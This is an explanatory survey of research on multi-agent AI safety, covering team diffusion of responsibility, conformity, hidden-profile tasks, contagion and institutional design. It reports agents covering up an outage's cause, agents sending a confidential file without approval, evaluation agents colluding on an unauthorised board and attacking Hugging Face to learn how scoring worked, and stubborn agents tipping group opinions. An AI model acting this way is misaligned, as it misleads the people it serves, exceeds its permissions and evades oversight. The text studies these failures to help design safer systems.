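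The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to act less when others could act instead. They used a language model to check the transcripts for three behaviours: whether any agent had run the finished sepsis program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the ordinary teams' programs. After the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points.

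This supports their explanation, but they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so something else might have caused both the lack of testing and the bad results. On the news task, the same adjustment only reduced the gap from about 12 points to 10, so a lack of testing explains little of that gap.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements before dividing the job, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code. On the sepsis task, teams organised this way caught about 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams, and more than single agents did. On the news task, they closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary teams and single agents. The document alone did not lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made the coders more cautious in their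 own parts.

Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably help, perhaps because a duty shared by all eight still belongs to no one in particular. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since agents that take the initiative can do damage too. Developmental training that encourages agents to look beyond their own parts would have to teach them when an outside problem is serious enough to interrupt the work, but the subagent training described earlier mainly rewards them for doing what the orchestrator asks.

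### How far the result extends

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested for safety as an agent. The table puts all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Conduct gap, Opus 4.1 | Conduct gap, Opus 4.5 | Teams' business advantage, Opus 4.1 | Teams' business advantage, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.062 |
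| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.163 | 0.013 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.098 |

With Opus 4.5, the conduct gap between teams and single agents nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks. The teams' business advantage nearly disappeared too, which suggests that the Opus 4.1 teams had gained much of it through worse conduct. On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the conduct of single agents and teams by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap did not change. A better model can therefore improve a team's conduct without making it as good as a single agent's.

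Newer models did not solve the problem on the sepsis task. In the later experiments, teams of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 caught about 35 percentage points fewer cases than single agents, and teams of Mythos Preview caught 59 points fewer. Teams of the older Opus 4.1 were about 5 points behind. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The two studies organised their teams differently, so they don't establish a clear trend over time. But the results show that a developer can't infer how a team will behave from its model's age or from a good result on another task.

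GPT models showed no general gap between single agents and teams. Even single GPT-4.1 agents scored poorly for conduct, which left little room for teams to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and single agents frequently got better business results than teams. The first grader used Claude's constitution, an odd standard for another company's models, so Shen and colleagues built a second from OpenAI's published Model Spec. With that grader, single agents and teams differed only in some scenarios, by 1.4 points for the bank and 0.3 for a company that wanted a higher valuation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it trained these models on the Model Spec, so a low score may mean only that the grader used the wrong standard.

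For Claude, the comparison measures whether conduct that fits a published document continues when agents work in a team. It doesn't show whether the single agent's conduct was right. Most single Opus 4.5 agents wrote sepsis programs that tended to treat every patient, which saves the most lives within the test but which no hospital with a limited budget could adopt. A team that treats fewer people differs from the single agent, but a doctor might not always consider its choice worse.

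How the researchers organised the consulting teams made little difference. They sampled 90 teams that varied in size (3 to 16 agents), hierarchy, mix of roles and who could email whom. The share of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered far more than any of these. It isn't clear why structure mattered so little when the problem comes from dividing the work, but perhaps every arrangement they tried gave most agents a narrow role.

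Evidence from other groups is mixed. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave harmful requests to six models, alone and in pairs where one agent could delegate to the other. Full compliance was more common in pairs for four models and less common for the other two, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the delegating agent's instructions also pressured it to complete the task, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a pilot in which agents cared for the survivors of a simulated plane crash. The single agent took command and imposed rules on the survivors, while the team of three sometimes let them decide but also lost track of who was alive. With three runs of each kind, the researchers could not tell whether teamwork caused the difference.

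Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic tasks on which a single agent behaves well but a team of the same model does not. Their results support this well, but they give little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose jobs in which profit and good conduct conflict.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Dividing a job does less harm when the parts don't depend on each other. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, with a forum where they could coordinate. A group running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, and one agent missing a flaw didn't undermine the others' work. Within the main code of each project, the group found about as many flaws per unit of computing as agents that worked separately. Dividing a job causes problems when the right answer depends on combining what different agents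 know.

Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies and that a bridge leads there. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out West City by itself, but together they do. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

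Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, such as hiring someone or buying a property, with two options to choose from. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of trials, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups did worse than the 50% expected from a single coin toss because the evidence they shared pointed to the wrong option and discussion did not correct it.

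Li and colleagues found the same weakness in 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with complete information were right 80.7% of the time. Human groups also struggled, reaching 38.5% after discussion on three of the tasks, while people with all the facts reached 60.4%. On the same three tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% and single agents with all the facts scored 73.3%, so GPT-4.1 was better than people at using the facts but worse at sharing them in discussion.

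The agents' main difficulty was sharing what they knew. When the researchers made every GPT-4.1 agent disclose everything it knew in its first message, accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Instructing agents to share all their information helped much less, with accuracy reaching 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Agents apparently don't recognise which of their facts the others lack.

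A simple routine also raised accuracy, to 80% for GPT-4.1 and to more than 70% for two Gemini models. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. Developmental training could teach this sort of habit if it gave agents practice with partners who knew things they did not.

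Facts can also disappear after an agent has reported them. Xie and colleagues had an agent write a parliamentary committee's report from witnesses' evidence. The witnesses had attached two limitations, such as a small sample, to their main claims. Depending on the model, the report left out both limitations for between 20% and 65% of the claims it cited, and someone who read only the report couldn't tell they were missing. In a test with legal cases, by contrast, only 2.9% of rulings repeated a false statement that the agent could check against the record. The agents were much better at catching a clear error than at passing on a doubt.

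Rohit Krishnan's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a small simulation of a service company in which five agents, each with a different job, dealt with an outage at an important customer. The finance agent described the cause as "release timing" and left out a decision to hold an approval. The engineering agent based its account on this and also omitted the decision, and the operations agent updated the official record to match. In the fifth round, all five received evidence of the real cause but kept to their story. The billing system's clock ended up stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit.

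A single agent given the same events kept an accurate record. Krishnan says he tried several scenarios before one produced the problem. In the earlier ones, the agents stayed honest when a cover-up was too obvious or when they could all see the same document. He doesn't report how often the failure occurred, so his simulation shows how a false record can come about without anyone lying, but not how likely that is.

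### Whom to believe

If groups fail because their members give too little weight to what a single member says, developers might train agents to trust each other more, but that could make them easier to deceive. In Anthropic's earlier test with one lying scout among four, newer models closed more of the gap between trusting every report and detecting the liar perfectly, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

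Anthropic concludes that more trust would help with hidden profiles and hurt with liars, while more suspicion would do the reverse. This is true if trust increases uniformly, but Mythos 5 did well on both tests. An agent can do this by distinguishing between two kinds of disagreement. The lying scout contradicted other scouts about something they had also seen, whereas an agent with a decisive private fact disputes only the conclusion that others drew without it.

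A clever liar would exploit this distinction by lying only about things that no one else can see. The listener then has almost no way to judge the message by its content, so it needs to know how reliable the source has been. People learn this from reputation, but agents that have just met have no record of each other.

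## Conformity, similarity and the spread of behaviour through a population

An agent with no record of the others it meets can still see what most of them are doing, and it may copy them. Copying the majority helps when the majority is right, or when it only matters that everyone makes the same choice. But it can also keep a whole population following a bad practice that its members would not have chosen if they had started afresh.

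Agents in a large group may agree for three reasons. The first is conformity, an agent's tendency to choose something because most others have chosen it. The second is similarity, where agents make the same choice without any contact because they share a model, training or surroundings. The third is contagion, where a behaviour spreads from agent to agent through contact, even if hardly any agent behaved that way at first.

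Suppose 900 of 1,000 purchasing agents pick the same bad supplier. They might be so alike that each would have picked it without hearing from the others (similarity). Each might have picked it because most others already had (conformity). Or one agent might have recommended it to a few others, who passed the recommendation on (contagion). The list of purchases looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Hiding the agents' choices from one another would prevent conformity, and filtering their messages would slow contagion, but neither would help if the cause was similarity.

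### How a majority holds a group in place

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* measured conformity in nine language models. Seven were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the other two were small commercial models, GPT-5 mini and one from the Gemini family. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "gun control" and "gun rights". Most were political, but a few were trivial, such as "pizza" and "pasta".

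In a typical simulation, 50 copies of one model each start with one of the two opinions. At each step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of what all the others support, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The program shuffles the list and gives the agents new random names each time. An agent has no memory of earlier turns and cannot see which opinion it held before.

The researchers describe the state of the group by its lean, m, which is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. If all the agents support A, m is 1. If they are evenly split, m is 0, and if they all support B, m is −1. For nearly every model and pair, the chance that the next agent chooses A fits the formula

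P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so P runs from 0 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority. An agent with β = 0 picks A or B with equal probability, while one with a very large β nearly always joins the larger side. The number h is the agent's own bias, and a bias of 0.1 towards A has the same effect as moving 5% of the group from B to A.

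The table shows what the formula gives for β = 2 with a weaker and a stronger bias towards A.

| Share of the group supporting A | Chance that the next agent chooses A, h = 0.1 | Chance that the next agent chooses A, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 12% |
| 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Support for A tends to grow whenever an agent's chance of choosing A is higher than the share of agents that already support it. With h = 0.1, the tipping point is at about 40% support. A group that starts evenly split therefore moves towards A, and nearly all its members end up there. But if only 30% support A at the start, the next agent chooses A 23% of the time, and support shrinks further.

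A group that starts below the tipping point settles where m = tanh(β(m + h)), which in this example is near m = −0.93. About two agents in a group of 50 support A at any moment. The others are still biased towards A, and one occasionally switches to it. The next time the program picks that agent, the agent sees almost everyone supporting B and usually switches back.

With h = 0.3, the chance of choosing A is always higher than the share supporting A, so the group returns to A from any starting point. The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is

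h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this is 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. A contrary majority is stable if the agents' bias is weaker than that. For β = 3 the boundary rises to 0.43, because stronger conformity can hold back a stronger bias. If β is 1 or less, no contrary majority can last, but the group can't reach firm agreement on a neutral question either. "Stable" needs a small qualification, since a long enough run of chance choices would free any finite group, but the wait can be extremely long.

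Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, behaved this way when it had to choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification. When 30% of agents supported it at the start, some groups settled on each option, and when 10% did, virtually all settled on biological sex classification. Groups of the same model always moved to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents supported it at first. Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair, so the risk depends on both the model and the question.

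More than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the risky region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for the Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the theory, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model was biased against. The formula predicted well which groups would stay with that opinion.

### Tipping a group and bringing it back

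The researchers also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. When they added 35 of them to a group of 50 that supported gender self-identification, the group switched sides and stayed there after they removed the stubborn agents. On renewable energy, they added 225 stubborn opponents to a group of 50, but the group went back to its old opinion after they removed the opponents.

The current majority preserves the effect of earlier events, even though the agents have no memory. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the theory implies that it takes about 15 stubborn agents to tip a group of 50 away from A. About six stubborn supporters of A could later tip it back, because the agents are biased towards A. Without those supporters, the group stays in the state the attackers left it in.

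In the naming game described earlier, the number of committed agents required also varied widely between models and letters. In the most vulnerable cases here, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the population was enough. An attacker might need even fewer agents outside the laboratory, because an agent responds to the opinions it sees, and a handful of accounts that post constantly could look like a majority.

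### What "misaligned" means here

In these results, "misaligned" means only that a group supports the opposite of the opinion it would have reached if its members had started evenly split. Nobody judged which opinion was better. A group that would normally choose pizza but gets stuck on pasta counts as misaligned. Many developers would prefer their models to take no side on gun control, and by that standard the group fails whichever opinion it settles on.

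The researchers estimated h from agents that were looking at a list of other agents' opinions, so it doesn't measure what an agent prefers when alone, either. The paper argues that each agent would still pass ordinary safety tests, which is plausible, but it doesn't report any such tests. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" for groups that depart from their members' initial preferences, but they are clearer that this does not directly correspond to misalignment with human values.

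The agents also had no memory and were given no reasons for any opinion, and the researchers turned off or minimised any reasoning before the answer. With so little information, following the majority isn't obviously foolish. Suppose 45 other agents support A and four support B, and each formed its opinion independently with a 60% chance of being right. The odds in favour of A are then more than 16 million to one. But if 44 of A's supporters simply copied the other one, all 45 count as a single opinion, and the four dissenters are more likely to be right. An agent can't tell from the list which situation it is in. Agents that are copies of one another are much closer to the second, so they have good reason to distrust a large majority.

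A contrary majority also needs another source, since groups that began evenly split settled on the opinion they were biased towards. Attackers could create one, or it could result from an ordinary software upgrade. Agents running on a new model might join a population a few at a time, when agents running on the old model had already formed a majority against the new model's bias. This seems more likely than an attack, and could happen without anyone intending it.

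The basic effect does not depend on the exact wording of the prompt. The researchers tried five prompts with three models, and the S-shaped curve appeared every time, although which opinion pairs were at risk could vary with the prompt. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

### Does a larger group agree more easily?

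De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied conformity on its own in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), before they worked on the later experiment. They gave agents two meaningless options, so the agents had little reason to prefer either one except that the majority favoured it. In groups of 50, agents running on Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while those running on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

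A short calculation explains why size should matter. Even if all the others agree, an agent dissents with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, and this number falls below one only if

β > ½ ln N.

To reach agreement, larger groups need agents that conform more. A group of 50 needs a β of about 2, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. For most of the models, however, the pull of the majority weakened as the group grew, so each model has a size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely: about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested.

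When a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree, researchers split it by opinion and let each part try again. The parts kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, and one group of 25 then agreed quickly.

The study compares these limits with the 150 to 300 people who can supposedly stay together as an informal group. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* rightly treats the comparison with caution. People keep a group together through relationships, shared goals and institutions, while these agents only read a list and picked an option. De Marzo told the site that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination but do not mean that agents can work together on complex tasks. ScienceAlert also warns that coding agents might keep using an inefficient design because it is already common in the codebase.

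Group size had a different effect in the naming-game experiments by Flint and colleagues. When GPT-4o agents had to agree on either "White" or "African", 60% of groups of three settled on "African". The share rose to 72% for groups of ten, 98% for groups of 100 and 100% for groups of 1,000. In a small group, whichever word gets ahead by luck tends to win, but in a large group luck averages out, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to their history decides the result.

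Larger groups were less likely to agree in one experiment and more predictable in the other. These results are compatible because agents in the first saw the whole group's opinions, while agents in the second saw only their latest partners'. The 1,000-agent study is harder to reconcile with the later conformity study, which also showed agents the whole group's opinions. In that later study, which used three newer models and groups of 20 to 500, the pull of the majority stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' bias weakened. Larger groups would therefore get stuck more easily on an opinion that goes against their bias. The different models may explain why the two studies disagree, but nobody has tested this directly.

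A developer can't test ten agents and assume that a thousand will behave the same way. Ariel Flint said in an announcement by City St George's, a university in London, that current tests may miss risks that appear only at certain group sizes, because nobody thought to vary the number of agents.

### Groups that exchange reasons

Real agents can usually explain their opinions. In a variant of their experiment, Flint and colleagues let agents add a brief justification to each choice, and collective bias still appeared and grew with group size. They had too few results to tell whether a group would also reverse its members' preferences.

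*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng et al., 2026) tested discussion on a much larger scale, with more than 10,000 simulated communities. A typical community had 32 agents running on one of four small models. In each of eight rounds, every agent sent its opinion and one reason for it to the agents it was connected to. The program sorted the messages each agent received by whether they came from friendly or unfriendly connections. Each agent then reconsidered its opinion.

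Some communities discussed competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. Each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem, which gave it a little expertise of its own. Other communities discussed political statements, and each agent played a person with a particular background and outlook.

In both cases, the agents usually started unsure and grew more confident as they talked. On the mathematics problems, they also became more accurate. With all four models, more communities switched from a wrong answer to the right one than the other way round. The initial majority did not always win, and agents with the right answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one. Discussion can therefore counteract conformity, at least when a good reason is easy to recognise.

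Mathematics is a favourable case because an agent that receives the key step of a solution can check it. When Anthropic's groups had to combine private facts about a job candidate or a property, agents could not check a fact that only one of them knew, and discussion led most groups to the wrong choice. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* mentions follow-up studies, not yet peer-reviewed, which suggest that models will go along with a factually wrong majority.

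The political discussions had no correct answer, but with three of the four models, communities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. This is difficult to interpret because, if most communities started on the left, even random changes of opinion would move more of them right than left. Whatever its cause, the drift would matter to the people affected by the agents' decisions, and testing each agent's political views before the discussion would not have revealed it.

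El and colleagues then fitted an equation much like the one for conformity, with separate strengths for friendly and unfriendly connections. Friendly connections drew opinions together more strongly than unfriendly ones drove them apart, which helps explain why communities tended towards agreement instead of splitting into hostile camps. The equation predicted the next opinions from the current ones with 75% to 86% accuracy, on a measure where always predicting "no change" would score 50%. Accuracy fell to between 61% and 77% when the equation had to predict a whole discussion from the opening opinions.

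Chance limits how well any such equation can predict what a community will do. The researchers ran each community four times with the same agents, question and connections, and the runs frequently ended differently. It is easier to predict how many communities will change sides than which ones.

They also ran one test with a mix of models from different developers, using 32 agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The equation predicted the next opinions about as well as before, with 80% to 82% accuracy. This test is useful because nearly all the other experiments on conformity used copies of one model. The result suggests that the same equation can describe agents with different training, but not that such agents conform less.

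### Agents that act alike without contact

Copying can't explain every case in which agents behave alike. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name, although all 30 had started at the same moment and had little opportunity to copy one another. In a writing workshop where agents could write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". This is cleaner evidence, because agents in different runs had no contact.

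Being able to talk to each other did not make agents' choices more varied. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can translate its own code. The agents could have divided up the possibilities, but many worked on similar projects and ran into the same problems.

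Duplicate story titles do no harm, but agents that act alike can also exhaust a shared resource. In one run of the job-queue experiment, the agents sent so many requests that the system accepted fewer than one in 20,000 of them. Anthropic attributes this to the agents' similarity, which is surely part of the explanation. But each agent also had an incentive to send more requests than its rivals, so very different agents might have flooded the system too.

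Similarity matters most when agents make mistakes. In a correlated failure, many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, training or surroundings. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a serious error on a given day. On average, ten will make it, however similar they are, but how much that number varies from day to day depends heavily on their similarity.

| How the agents' errors are related | Average number of errors | Typical deviation from the average |
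|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 3 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between any two agents | 10 | 32 |
| Always the same | 10 | 99 |

If the errors are independent, a day with 50 of them will practically never happen. If the agents always make the same errors, 99 days out of 100 pass without any, and on the remaining day all 1,000 agents fail. A bank could absorb ten bad loan decisions a day but perhaps not a thousand at once. Testing one agent at a time can measure the 1% error rate but not how correlated the agents' errors are, so two populations with identical solo results can carry very different risks.

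### Whether varied upbringings would help

One response is to make the agents less alike. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models, but still to resemble one another much more than people do.

Developmental training could make agents more varied if developers trained each one separately, with different experiences and companions. It would add no variety if they trained one agent and copied it, and perhaps little if the same language model wrote every agent's training text.

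The conformity study compared the biases of its nine models across all the opinion pairs, and most pairs of models leaned in the same directions. Models from the same family were the most alike, but those from different companies usually agreed to some extent too, probably because they were trained on overlapping text. The tests of mixed teams mentioned at the start also found that models from different families can share blind spots. Mixing current models should therefore reduce correlated failures, but by less than the number of companies involved would suggest.

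Variety also gives limited protection against conformity. Suppose half of a large population has a bias of 0.3 towards A, the other half has an equal bias towards B, and all of them have β = 2. According to the formula, this split is unstable, and about 96% of the agents end up on whichever side gets ahead. The split lasts if the biases are twice as strong. A developer who wants agents to keep diverse opinions when they interact therefore needs agents whose differences are large compared with their tendency to conform.

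Training agents to ignore majorities would solve this, but agents with a β below 1 could not settle on a side of the road to drive on. Researchers could test whether an agent follows the majority on conventions but not on matters of conduct by using the formula to estimate β separately for each kind of question. The conformity study covered only questions about opinions and tastes, so it doesn't show whether models already make this distinction.

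Variety also makes shared conventions harder to reach. A hospital might want three unrelated models to check a diagnosis but identical ones to keep its records in a consistent format.

### Behaviour that spreads by contact

A behaviour can spread without a majority already using it, because one agent can find a trick that works and show it to another, which passes it on. Whether the trick spreads depends on how many others each user shows it to and what fraction of them adopt it. If each user shows it to 20 others and 4% adopt it, each user produces 0.8 new users on average, and the trick dies out after reaching about five agents. If each user shows it to 30 others at the same adoption rate, the average rises to 1.2, and the number of new users can keep growing until there are no more agents to reach.

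The agents are equally susceptible in both populations and differ only in their number of contacts, so testing an agent alone would give the same result for both. The arithmetic is also fairly encouraging, because a moderate reduction in contact, or in the share of agents that adopt the behaviour, can be enough to stop an outbreak without making agents immune to bad influences.

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), biased agents held fixed, extreme views while others gradually adjusted theirs as they talked. The adjustable agents moved towards the biased ones in both opinions and word choice. The researchers expected wording to converge even where opinions shifted only moderately, which would make imitation harder to notice in a survey of opinions. The set-up made this drift likely, though, because the biased agents could influence others without being influenced themselves.

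Contagion is often hard to recognise outside such experiments. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that about 200,000 verified agents have joined since January 2026. At first glance, the agents seemed to have started their own religion. An idea like that might spread from agent to agent, but agents running on similar models might also each produce it independently when placed on a site full of other agents. Science News calls Moltbook "the social network that isn't social", and frequent posting does not necessarily mean that agents influence each other much.

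The most serious case so far is OpenAI's incident of July 2026, in which agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported its findings in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents cited their peers' behaviour as a reason for their own. METR thought the main motive was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

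The agents communicated so much that contagion is a natural explanation, and it is consistent with agents citing their peers. But the records might look much the same if agents were conforming, joining because hundreds of others already had. Similarity must also have played some part, since the agents faced similar tasks and had the same developer, and some might have attempted something like the attack without reading any messages. Subagent training may also have made them more willing to follow one another, as OpenAI suspects.

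While 700 agents joined the attack, roughly 500 did not. Those 500 may have refused, never seen the relevant messages or been busy. If most of them saw the messages and refused, the behaviour was much less contagious than it appears from the total. If most never saw the messages, the attack might have grown further with more time.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the evaluation in a sealed simulation, with no real company to attack. Some agents would have no contact with others, some would see a single agent begin an attack, and some would see that most of their peers had already joined one. The number of attacks by the isolated agents would measure the effect of similarity, and any increases in the second and third groups would measure what contagion and conformity added, respectively.

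## Norms, sanctions and institutions among agents

People rely on norms, sanctions and institutions, as well as good character, to stop bad behaviour from spreading. A norm is a shared expectation about how the members of a group ought to act. A sanction is a reward or penalty for an action, such as praise, a fine or exclusion. An institution is a standing set of rules, roles and sanctions that shapes what agents do to one another. Examples include courts, fishing cooperatives and online marketplaces with rules for their sellers.

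An agent can value honesty even if everyone around it lies, but a norm against lying exists only if members of a group expect honesty from one another. Testing an agent alone can therefore reveal its values but not the norms of the group it will join.

Norms also differ from pure conventions. A driver wants to keep left if everyone else does, so that convention needs little enforcement, but a norm against overfishing requires each agent to give something up. In *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom distinguished rules, which state a penalty for breaking them (an "or else"), from norms, which don't. "Sellers must set their prices independently" is a norm, and it becomes a rule if the platform adds that it will fine sellers who don't.

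### The case for designing institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue, in a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that safe groups of agents need designed institutions as well as aligned models. They start from the premise that agents increasingly share resources they could ruin. This is already true of coding agents, if not yet of most others.

They add that sharing brings back familiar human problems, including free-riding, overuse and cycles of punishment. The collapsing fisheries in GovSim support this. They also assume that current alignment methods don't solve these problems, because those methods mostly teach a model to respond well to people. That is a claim about today's training, and an agent that gave enough weight to other principals would avoid some of these problems without any institution.

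The argument also depends on institutions changing how a group behaves even when its members stay the same. If they do, researchers should test models together with the rules they will operate under. Those rules can be designed, but institutions can also grow out of repeated interactions, as Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want sanctions that agents can understand and that are legitimate, proportionate and reversible, not more punishment for its own sake.

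One reply is that institutions fail if their members don't support or understand them. A rule that nobody supports has to be monitored everywhere, and in a society of agents the monitors may be agents too. Cosmos Institute's *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* favours designed constraints but accepts that they "don't do away with the need for aligned models".

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested how much understanding matters. An agent working for one organisation had a confidential file and a job that needed a specialist. Sending the file to an outside specialist earned 10 points but was forbidden without approval. Getting approval first earned 9 points, and using an inside specialist earned between 2 and 10, depending on the run. Each version of the experiment had 384 runs, split among four models.

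Agents sent the file out improperly in 46 runs when they weren't told the rule, in 27 when they were given a brief version, and in none when they were given a detailed one. Adding the file's original permissions to the detailed version led to seven violations, so more information doesn't always help.

A program that checked every transfer also kept violations at zero, but it blocked attempts in 51 runs. In 44 of those, the agent went on to finish the job properly. A record of no violations can therefore mean either that agents followed the rule or that their attempts to break it were blocked. Only one agent made decisions in each run, so the experiment tested whether an agent understood a rule, not how agents behave under a rule they share.

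### How a rule changes an agent's choice

In the earlier example of ten agents sharing a server, each could flood it with requests for a net gain of 0.8 to its own principal. Suppose a monitor detects half of these floods and charges a fine F. Breaking the rule is then worth

0.8 − 0.5F,

so the fine must exceed 1.6 to deter an agent that only weighs payoffs. If the monitor detects one flood in ten, the fine must exceed 8. Mistakes matter too. If the monitor catches half of the offenders but also fines 10% of innocent agents, obeying the rule costs 0.1F, and the fine has to exceed 0.8/0.4 = 2.

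Good values reduce the fine needed to deter an agent. An agent that gives each of the other nine principals a weight of 0.2 values the flood at 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, so a fine above 0.88 deters it. An agent that obeys the rule as a duty needs no fine. But a fine doesn't deter an agent that has no money and doesn't mind being shut down, which is one reason Törnberg wants the person or organisation operating each agent to be answerable for it.

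Reputation works like a fine that other agents impose by refusing to deal with an offender later. They have to recognise the offender, and Törnberg warns that operators can copy agents, replace them or change their identities. If a new identity costs 0.3, an agent can flood the server, start again under another name and still gain 0.5. A platform could demand a deposit of more than 0.8 from newcomers, but this would also keep out honest agents that can't afford it.

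A binding contract changes the payoffs before the agents act. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose both agents agree that a defector must pay 3 to an agent that cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from defecting. Each agent therefore does best to cooperate whatever the other does. Contracts gave the highest average payoffs in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, where enforcement was certain. Outside a game, agents may disagree about whether one of them has broken the contract.

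An arbitrator can settle such disputes, and can also change how agents bargain before a dispute begins. In the bargaining example, the two contracts are worth (10, 2) and (5, 5), and both sides get nothing if they disagree. Suppose an arbitrator will instead toss a coin between the contracts when talks fail. The agents' expected payoffs from failure are then 7.5 and 3.5. Both principals are sure to get something, but each agent has less reason to compromise because holding out is safer.

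Nobody appears to have tested arbitration between AI agents in this way. Törnberg thinks appeals will repeat the original bias unless the second judge is independent of the first. That independence is hard to arrange if both judges run on the same model. In the simulated peer review described earlier, the second agent hardly ever overruled the first.

### Agents that choose their own sanctions

In the public-goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues described earlier, the seven agents chose each round whether to join the group with sanctions. Spending one token on a reward gave the recipient one token, while spending one on punishment took three from the recipient. The experiment was modelled on a 2006 experiment with people, whose results appear in the first row.

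| | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The Llama agents joined the group with sanctions as readily as people did and contributed about as much. But unlike people, who mostly punished, every model mostly rewarded.

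Deterring free-riding takes more tokens with rewards than with punishment. If all seven agents are in one group, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens worse off than if it had contributed nothing. To make up for this, the others would have to spend 16 tokens rewarding each contributor in every round. Six tokens of punishment would cancel the gain from free-riding, and nobody has to spend them as long as the threat works. A group that hardly ever punishes therefore depends on its members being willing to contribute anyway. The Llama agents were willing, but they never faced a persistent free rider trained by another developer.

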